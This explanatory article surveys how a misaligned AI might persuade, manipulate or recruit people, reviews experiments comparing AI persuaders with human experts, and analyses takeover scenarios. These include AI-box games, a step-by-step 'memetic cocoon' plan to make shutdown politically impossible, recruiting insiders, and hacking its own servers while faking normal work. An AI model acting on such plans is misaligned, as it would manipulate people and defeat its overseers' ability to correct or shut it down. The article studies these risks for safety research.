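# Persuasion, manipulation and recruitment of people by misaligned AI

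## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and recruitment

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from AI, study how such a system might act on those goals. It might use technical means, such as breaking into computer networks. It might also work through people by winning followers, steering users and officials, hiring helpers or setting its opponents against one another.

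Human helpers could make up for what a misaligned AI lacks. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no body, so it cannot carry a parcel or open a locked door. It is not a legal person, so it cannot own a company or sign a lease. It runs on hardware that belongs to somebody else, who can switch it off or retrain it. The people whose job is to check the system could also help it, merely by believing it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention this possibility among the risks of persuasive AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. An AI mostly cannot use force. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) judged physical coercion to be beyond the systems of the time, though they allowed that robotics might change this. That leaves words and money, and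 researchers disagree about whether those would be enough to gain power.

Misalignment is also different from misuse. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe misuse as people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and misalignment as harm that occurs without the user intending it. In the main experiments on AI persuasion, researchers instructed the systems to persuade, so the results are good evidence of what a system can do when told to, but weak evidence of what it would attempt unprompted.

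### The main terms

Suppose an AI system needs a technician to keep a server running past its shutdown date. One request is enough to illustrate six terms.

| Term | Meaning | With the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, honest or dishonest | The AI argues that the server still does useful work |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement | It plays on the technician's guilt over an old mistake |
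| Deception | Manipulation that works by causing a false belief | It writes that the manager has approved the extension |
| Coercion | Leaving someone only one acceptable option | It threatens to publish the technician's private messages |
| Payment | Offering a reward for an act | It offers $500 |
| Recruitment | Getting a person to act repeatedly on another party's behalf, whether or not the person knows whom they serve | The technician does the same again every month |

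Persuasion is the umbrella term here, as it is for El-Sayed and colleagues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also uses it for building relationships, capturing attention and even inventing new religions. Jones and Bergen point out that the umbrella sense is practical because a system told to change someone's mind will probably mix fair arguments with unfair ones, and experiments measure their combined effect.

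Coercion worsens a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves the options unchanged and impairs how the person chooses among them. A technician who gives in to blackmail understands the situation and may even be choosing sensibly among bad options. Payment ordinarily does neither, but offering $500 to a technician who faces eviction can be exploitation, the word El-Sayed and colleagues use for unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances. Recruitment differs from the other five methods in the table because it is a continuing relationship, which any of them could produce.

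Philosophers have not settled where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) sorts most theories into three families, and each faces counterexamples. Theories on which manipulation bypasses reason often require it to be hidden, which excludes nagging and guilt trips because the target will almost certainly notice them. If any non-rational influence counts, however, so do graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview. Theories of manipulation as trickery have trouble with charm and peer pressure. Theories of manipulation as pressure handle those tactics better but cannot cover subtle misdirection. Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. The definition in the table, subverted judgement, treats secrecy as a strong sign of manipulation without requiring it.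 *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, on which an AI manipulates when it covertly steers a user toward an objective hidden from that user. This suits research on chatbots with secret aims, but it excludes open guilt trips.

Many definitions also require intent, which software may not have. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer a working substitute, under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Jones and Bergen use a related test for what they call strategic deception, in which a system gives true answers when its instructions or incentives favour truth and false ones when they favour falsehood. Distinguishing strategic deception from accidental error matters a great deal for predicting a system's next answer, because only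 strategic errors consistently favour the system's goal.

### Four borderline cases

An AI can deceive while telling only truths, by choosing which ones to tell. Carroll and colleagues give the human example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and describes recent, real plane crashes. Each statement is accurate but the resulting impression of danger is false, so this is deception under the definition above. But all advocates choose which facts to present. When Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on human participants, even the comparison group, who never spoke to the AI, read cards whose arguments favoured one side. Jones and Bergen see no clear line here. The most useful question is what role the speaker claims. People discount what a known advocate says, whereas someone who thinks an adviser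 is neutral assumes they are getting the whole picture. An assistant that picks its facts to serve a hidden goal is therefore manipulating its user. An AI that declares itself a campaigner usually is not, unless it leaves the listener with a belief that its own information contradicts.

When an AI pays a stranger to collect a package without saying why, it is primarily using payment. The stranger weighs the money against the trouble and may decide quite reasonably, since couriers seldom know what they are carrying. A definition based on hidden objectives, like the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, comes close to counting this errand as manipulation, which seems too hasty. The AI's silence becomes deception if the AI uses it to maintain a false belief that the stranger relies on, such as that the client is human or that the package is harmless. The arrangement becomes recruitment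 if the stranger runs the errand every week rather than once. The stranger is then an operative, meaning a recruited person who carries out tasks in the physical world or inside an institution.

A helper also doesn't have to believe anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case in which a man fakes suicidal intent to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her or him to admit the man anyway. The man needed both people's help, and he got it by changing what the officer believed and the situation the psychiatrist faced.

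The third case is a lonely user whose chatbot tells her every night how perceptive she is. Here the theories disagree most, since she may believe nothing false and nobody threatens her. Her loneliness tips the balance towards calling this manipulation, because praise that would have little effect on someone with a full life can win her trust, and exploiting such a weakness bypasses her judgement. It is less clear whether the chatbot has an aim. Language models tend to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy. A likely source, according to Carroll and colleagues, is that developers train models on human approval, which gives the models an incentive to obtain it by whatever means work. Such flattery may have no plan behind it. But the philosopher Marcia Baron, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that aiming to get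 one's way while being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation, and much sycophancy plausibly meets that standard. A misaligned AI would be more dangerous than a merely sycophantic one because it might follow the praise with a request.

Finally, an AI might announce that it wants to be free of its developers' control, give its reasons, and find people willing to help. Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. These supporters know what they are supporting. The AI is still misaligned, because its developers reject its goal, and supporters who keep working for it are recruits. A safeguard that detected only lies would miss them. But an AI that is frank about its aim could manipulate people by misleading them about the consequences, or by openly using guilt and peer pressure.

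### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In the usual experiment, researchers ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them, the persuadees, to talk with an AI that argues for the statement, and the rest to a control group. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again.

Random assignment is needed because people who choose to discuss, say, immigration with a chatbot may differ from people who don't. If the groups are large, assigning people at random makes the groups similar on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured. The control group is needed because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so that everybody spent time typing to a partner and only the persuasion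 differed. They also averaged three 0–100 items, which makes the result less sensitive to the wording of any one item.

In an invented example, the control group moves from an average of 50 to 51 and the treated group from 50 to 64. The treated group rose by 14 points, but 1 of those points would have come anyway. The persuasive effect is the difference:

(64 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 13 points.

This average does not show that 13% of people switched sides, because the same average can result from different numbers of people switching. Suppose half of the treated group starts at 30 and half at 70, and everyone rises by 14. They finish at 44 and 84, the average is 64, and nobody has crossed the midpoint. If instead half start at 45 and half at 55, they finish at 59 and 69. The average is again 64, but half of the group has gone from opposing the statement to supporting it. Simon compares a shift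 of about ten points to a drinker who was mildly opposed to beer becoming lukewarm about it and still preferring white wine.

Researchers can only find out how many people switched sides by counting them. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in experiments where the AI's average effect was about 14 points, and found that 48% of the persuadees who began as opponents ended as supporters. That share doesn't measure the AI's effect, because some opponents would have switched without hearing any argument.

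Percentage points can also mislead because their meaning depends on the outcome being measured. When the outcome is signing a petition, an effect of 13 percentage points means 13 extra signatures for every 100 people. But when Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations out of a £1 bonus, one point meant an extra penny per person on average.

Some studies use other scales, such as seven steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To compare results, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the answers in the invented example had a standard deviation of 26 points, the 13-point effect would be 0.5 standard deviations. In a more divided public, with a standard deviation of 39 points, it would be about 0.33. The choice of control group matters just as much. Akbulut and colleagues compared their AI with one-sided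 cards, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to something like a leaflet. They aren't comparable with figures from a study that used a neutral chat as the control.

Researchers can also measure whether an effect persists by asking the same people again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). They argue that an effect that survives for months is unlikely to come from participants saying what they think the researchers want to hear. That is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but some of the 11 points that disappeared may still have come from participants trying to please the researchers.

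None of these numbers distinguishes manipulation from honest argument. A rating can move by the same amount whether the reasons given were good or bad, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

### Opinions, single acts and lasting service

An AI might change someone's opinion, get them to do a single thing, such as open a door, or get them to keep serving it, for example as its protector inside a company. Agreement ratings measure only opinion. The experiments so far give reasons not to treat evidence of one of these outcomes as evidence of the others, though people often do.

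Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the effect on signing was only weakly related to the effect on opinions. The correlation between the two (0 means no linear relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did, which may partly explain the weak relationship.

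A moderate correlation could go undetected with only fifteen and eight data points. The data also compare strategies with one another, so they do not show that a given person's opinions and acts are unrelated. However, the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, had similar results. On public policy, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition than the card readers were, with no detectable difference in donations. On investment, it led more people to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy, but not to ask for a meeting with an adviser. On health, it changed some beliefs but had no detectable effect on either act measured.

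These experiments are even weaker evidence about lasting service. Signing a petition takes a minute, and Linch cautions that donations of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about larger ones. The closest thing to a test of repeated action comes from the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, who offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later. The earlier conversation no longer had any detectable effect on what they gave. This does not show that an AI could not recruit anyone, because the participants had one short conversation and then heard nothing more, whereas a recruiter would stay in touch. Lasting service does not show that someone was persuaded, either. A courier who collects packages for months may be working only for the money, without having changed any opinion about the client.

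## The argument that an AI could gain power through people

People could help a misaligned AI by doing things for it or simply by letting it carry on. Writers on AI risk have worried about both since the early 2000s, usually as part of a larger story about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world that people cannot take back. The reasoning rests on five premises:

1. The AI has aims that people would resist if they understood them.
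2. It needs people to act for it, or at least to leave it alone, in order to achieve those aims.
3. It can reach enough of the right people.
4. It can move them to help.
5. Their help turns into power before anyone detects the effort and stops it.

An AI could gain power this way only if all five held, so a critic needs to defeat only one.

### What would make each premise false

An AI that had the goals its developers intended would have no reason to get around those developers. An AI would also have no use for followers if it had no lasting goals and merely answered one request after another. Even an AI with objectionable goals might not act on them. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw at least some realistic chance of success. People might also learn of the AI's goal and like it, but the conflict would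 remain as long as someone who could stop the AI still objected.

Whether the AI needs people depends on what it wants and what it can already do. An AI that could run its own power stations, chip factories and weapons would not need to persuade anyone, but it would still be dangerous. An AI with a small aim, such as finishing a calculation on a server it already uses, might not need people either, and that case is reassuring.

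A popular chatbot talks with millions of people, but few of them can open a data centre or change a law. If developers let only a handful of vetted staff talk to a system, it might never reach anyone who could help it gain power. Users might also consult several rival assistants, which would make it harder for any one assistant to mislead them.

An AI gains no power by reaching people who won't do what it asks. Hackenburg and colleagues' success with petitions gives little reason to expect that anyone would copy confidential files for an AI, though money or threats might work where argument fails.

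Finally, the helpers might have no real power, or someone might report the AI. Some sceptics compare power to a market in which any easy gain attracts competitors. They argue that people notice strange events and push back, unlike a computer with a security hole, which stays vulnerable until somebody patches it. Others reply that Lenin and Hitler also faced opposition and still won enough power to remake their countries. They add that an AI could back many ambitious people at once and drop the ones who failed. The historical examples show that such a rise is possible, but not that anyone can bring one about reliably. Most would-be dictators fail, and backing many of them would give opponents many chances to notice what the AI was doing.

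The five premises are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply them as if they were. For example, an AI that needs a million supporters has to reach and influence more people than one that needs a single engineer, and is also much more visible.

### How the idea developed

The oldest part of the argument is about persuading one person who is determined to refuse. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was debating people who wanted to keep any powerful AI in a sealed computer with only a text link to its programmers. He said that an AI much smarter than a human would persuade them to let it out, and he offered to play the AI. In each game, a volunteer acted as gatekeeper in a private online chat of at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and would receive $10 in the first game, or $20 in the second, for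 holding out. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing a particular phrase.

Both gatekeepers in Eliezer Yudkowsky's first two AI-box games let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported winning one and losing two of three more games, played after people had started offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. Tuxedage also reported victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and called winning much easier than most people assume.

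These games are hard to learn from. Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what worked. The gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape. His rules gave the gatekeeper sole authority over the decision, required them to keep talking, and ruled out consulting friends. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, the results count against the claim that no words could ever sway a person who has resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky also proposed a version in which all or a majority of a committee would have to agree to the release, which would be closer to how a careful organisation guards something dangerous, but he said he had no time to run it.

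Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats persuasion as one of several abilities that might help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists six of these "superpowers". One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control and win support. The others are strategizing, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a far higher bar than persuading one gatekeeper to release it. But an AI could use one skill to acquire another, so a socially clumsy system that was good at AI research might make itself persuasive. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and only then acts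 openly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a future AI and humans to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether they might instead be like an elephant and a mouse.

Later arguments did not depend on overwhelming intelligence. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered AI tools that people would use on one another, such as feeds that select the news, persuasive chatbots, and a "coach" that reads someone's past conversations and suggests how to win them over. He expected the tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them, and society to become somewhat worse at reasoning together. Even that worried him, because such a society would be slower to notice and solve problems, including the problem of controlling AI, and might lose its chance to prevent a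 takeover long before one happened. He gave 5% credence to persuasion tools being a more important problem than traditional AI alignment. Because the essay is mostly about people pursuing their own aims, it gives little reason to think that an AI would seek followers, but it does give a reason to doubt that an AI's opponents would respond in time.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, asked whether highly persuasive AI might arrive at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 15% probability to an AI so compelling that about half of people would come to trust it above other sources for at least the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie. She gave 30% each to a companion that, after some months, influenced about half of its users as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, and to an assistant that earned users' trust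 on everyday questions and then shaped their beliefs about things they couldn't check. Barnes described the numbers as very made-up. She judged persuasion, as a problem distinct from alignment, to be about a tenth the size of alignment failure, but suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs about as capable as a human working remotely could defeat humanity through their numbers. He set aside the question of why they would turn against people. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would want property they controlled. Human allies could rent servers and buy land for them,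 and because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger. The AIs might gain these allies through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise to treat them better after taking over. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reader doubted that the economy could make good use of so many new workers within about a year, but thought a takeover plausible even without such numbers.

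### Building a movement first

Karnofsky's AIs need people to rent and buy things for them. In the "memetic cocoon" scenario, an AI instead surrounds itself with so many supporters that switching it off becomes politically unthinkable. ("Memetic" refers to memes in the original sense, ideas that spread from person to person.)

The AI in this scenario can plan far ahead and influence beliefs on a large scale. However, it needs so much computing power that it can run in only a few data centres, and it has no quick way to make itself more capable. If it tried to seize factories or weapons, people might notice and shut it down. Words are cheaper than robots and arouse less suspicion, so the AI starts by making itself popular:

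1. It slips messages about its own importance into jokes and irony. The company that runs it tolerates this because users spend more time with the product.
2. Enthusiasts form a movement. The AI offers the most fervent something like a religion. It tells moderates about a partnership that will bring prosperity, and lets hard-headed people conclude that it will win anyway, so they had better join.
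3. The movement gains protection. Democracies hesitate to suppress religions and political causes, and the company's income now depends on the followers.
4. The AI and its followers supply something that outsiders rely on, so a shutdown would hurt people who never joined.
5. The movement gains political influence, and its prosperity attracts people who care only about the benefits.
6. Followers build the automated factories that the AI could not safely have seized. To stop it, a government would now have to harm a large and apparently contented population.

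After that, the AI no longer needs anyone's consent and can pursue its real aims.

Something slightly similar has already happened on a small scale. When OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, users who had become attached to it demanded its return. But persuading a company to restore a product is much easier than protecting an AI from a government that considers it dangerous.

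The scenario also requires its starting conditions to last, probably for years. If AI progress were fast, the AI could stop needing a movement before it had built one. If many developers had comparable systems, one of them might try a quicker route to power, and others might help expose the campaign. Ideas also spread by appealing to people, so a movement openly devoted to a goal that humans find pointless would lose followers to rivals with better promises. The AI could hide its goal and ask only that nobody switch it off. But its followers would then be loyal to what it had promised them, and might turn against it if it broke those promises too early.

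### Relying on a few helpers

Other scenarios need only a few people. An engineer might copy the AI to an outside server, or a chief executive might believe its claim that it is safe. People in these positions can act for the AI directly, while a mass movement mainly helps by making the public more willing to accept the AI's power. A movement can recruit openly if the AI hides its final aim, but a plot inside a company may collapse if one person reveals it.

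Suppose an AI approaches 50 employees for help, and each independently has a 5% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of reporting the approach. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 500 employees, a report is almost certain. These figures are invented, and a real AI could improve its odds by choosing people carefully and starting with innocent requests. But the example shows why small plots are easier to keep secret, and why it matters whether employees have somewhere to report a strange request and expect to be taken seriously.

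### How much persuasive skill an AI would need

Some writers think a slight advantage in persuasion would be enough for an AI to gain power if it could use that advantage everywhere. Kokotajlo argued that it would be a big deal if an idea spread at a 10% higher rate, or if requests succeeded 30% more often. Small differences can compound. If two messages start with equal audiences and one multiplies its audience by 10% more in each round of sharing, it will have about 6.7 times the other's audience after 20 rounds (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). This assumes that the rival never copies the technique and that neither message runs out of new listeners, which can't remain true for long. A slight advantage may also win sympathy without getting anyone to take a serious risk.

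Yudkowsky's claim about the sealed computer requires an AI to overcome someone who has decided in advance to refuse, which no human can reliably do. Barnes suggested that natural selection should have left few easy ways to control a person, because our ancestors benefited both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, had little success, though Barnes had the impression that the CIA didn't run it very well.

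Kokotajlo would reply that humans have never had enough data to perfect complicated persuasive strategies, whereas an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats between people and an AI, at $20 an hour. However, such training rewards the AI for what people say they believe right after a chat, which may not last or affect what they do.

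However, an AI might not need unusual skill. Barnes thought that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than brief political messages do, and that lack of time for personal conversation limits human persuaders. An AI could talk with millions of people at once, so with ordinary charm it could influence each of them as much as an opinionated spouse would, if they chose to spend the time with it. The evolutionary argument is weaker here because it concerns short encounters with untrusted parties, and people are less wary of companions.

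The persuasive skill an AI needs depends on what it asks for and how freely it can choose whom to ask. Getting past one stubborn gatekeeper might take superhuman skill, but human-level skill might be enough to find one sympathetic employee among thousands or to win the passive goodwill of people who already like the product.

### When an AI would choose other means

Persuading someone to help an AI is slow, and that person becomes a witness who may later change their mind. Paying someone is usually simpler for a single task, but the AI must first get the money, and payments leave records.

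An AI could use hacking to gain power without human accomplices. Karnofsky suggested that AIs might exploit security holes in their own company's servers and use the machines for themselves while faking the appearance of normal work. An AI confident of doing this undetected would run an unnecessary risk by recruiting an employee. But an AI cannot build a data centre or reassure worried legislators by hacking. Persuasion is most useful when the AI needs permission, because permission lasts only while enough people believe that the AI is safe or worth keeping.

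Automation would further reduce an AI's need for people. An AI that still depended on human workers could convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment, encourage people to build robots that could run the economy, and take over when the robots were ready. It would need people only until then, but their help could be enough to make the takeover possible.

The length of the phase depends on how AI develops. A commenter on *The problem*, an essay on AI takeover, considered a future in which AIs about as good as humans at all remote jobs exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones. The superhuman AIs would then arrive in a world crucially different from today's. A longer interval would give a misaligned AI more time to recruit supporters, but also give people more time to catch the attempt, perhaps with help from AIs they had better reason to trust.

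Anyone an AI tried to recruit while it still needed human help would have to consider what would happen once it no longer did. The AI might sincerely promise to look after its allies, as Karnofsky imagined, but they would then have no way to hold it to the promise.

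## How AI compares with human persuaders in experiments

Experiments on persuasion are mainly relevant to one premise of the argument about power, that an AI could persuade people to help it. An AI that argued better than professionals might persuade people a human recruiter would fail to convince.

Older AI systems had no clear advantage over human persuaders. In 2023 Huang and Wang published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. Those experiments predate the models that researchers have tested since, so their results are best treated as a baseline.

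By 2025 chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some people watched a 30 to 60 second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that American states charge their residents. Others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least, though Grok was still more persuasive than the video.

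On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points and a video advertisement had an effect of 5.9. The second figure is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, and Chen and colleagues instead took the result of an earlier study and adjusted it to fit their own participants. Their second experiment tested newer models but had no human comparison.

This comparison with short videos is useful for anyone planning an election campaign, because campaigns buy such videos. It is less useful for measuring skill, because the typical chatbot wrote 614 words during a conversation, far more than anyone can say in a minute. To find out whether AI is the better persuader, researchers have to put humans in the same kind of conversation.

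### Contests with expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, these people spent about 14 minutes typing with a partner about one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the pension age. Nobody told them whether the partner was human or AI.

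The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten questions by vote and did about eight hours of paid research. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the randomly chosen laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

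| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 43 debaters who returned were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured separately within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

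There was little sign that any individual human was more persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate for one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These individual estimates are rough because each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, depending on their group. The researchers pulled the estimates towards the group average to reduce noise, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

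The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write shorter messages and reply more slowly. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds to write, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the AI had to write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds, its lead was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

The AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters when it had to write as little as they did. The set-up also made the humans slower than they might have been elsewhere. To keep out AI-written text, the platform blocked copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. People also speak much faster than the debaters typed (about 34 words a minute), while an AI on the telephone has to talk at a speed its listener can follow.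 Humans might therefore do better in a call or a meeting, though Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. An AI that mostly reaches people through a chat window would keep its advantage.

### Asking for money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with 18 canvassers from the same firm at raising money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36 from each. The sums in the experiment were far smaller because the people being persuaded were giving from a £1 bonus.

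In the first version of the paper, the AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence. The abstract described the AI as "nearly 3x more effective". In the revised version, the increases were 21.3 and 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. Neither ratio is very reliable. The confidence interval for the canvassers in the first version ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that may be close to zero can give almost any multiple. The difference between the two effects is more reliable, and in the first version it was 10.8 pence, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1.

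The researchers had told the AI to focus on facts about what a donation achieves, but the people being persuaded rated it above the canvassers on all seven tactics in a questionnaire, including stirring their emotions. The gap was widest for getting them to make a concrete plan to donate. The AI may have used all seven tactics, or people may have rated it highly because it had impressed them in other ways.

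This is better evidence than an opinion rating because the money was real. But most people already approve of Save the Children, and an AI asking someone to pay for a server would be promoting a much less familiar cause.

### Why the AI did better

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it rapidly supplied factual claims that could be checked. It made about 37 of these claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of humans and AIs. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

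People's impressions of the slower AI also fit this explanation. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and people found the slower AI more human.

The idea came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's own moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply being told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated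 with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, surprisingly little given how much people worry about it.

However, neither team randomly assigned the number of claims itself. Telling a model to supply facts, or to write less, also changes how much it explains and how knowledgeable it sounds, and either of those could account for some of the persuasion.

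The debaters' results also fit the theory poorly. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, from about 3 per conversation to 4.6, without clearly making them more persuasive. They then matched the persuasiveness of a slowed-down AI that made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should still have been more persuasive. The humans must have had some other advantage, or their claims were better chosen.

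Chen and colleagues used the same factual instruction as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped some models slightly, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. In the petition experiments described earlier, supplying facts about the issue was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Supplying claims is therefore a good explanation of how AI changes people's opinions about policy, but a much less certain explanation of how it might get them to act. If an AI asked an engineer to break a security rule, the engineer would probably hesitate for reasons other than a lack of facts.

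Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Their experiments were unusually large and so had a better chance of detecting a difference, but the conversations also gave people more to read.

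### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried to make chatbots more persuasive by training a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one to send.

This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Someone without a big company's resources, or an AI without access to the most powerful models, could therefore build a competent persuader. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

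Barnes had imagined an AI that learned from about 30 million chats, so this was a very small-scale test of her idea. The modest gains for the best models are some evidence against a sudden leap to irresistible persuasion. They don't rule one out, because the method could only choose among replies the chatbot could already write, and it might learn to write new ones with much more data.

Gains in persuasion tended to come with a loss of accuracy. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those initially opposed by 26.5 points, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

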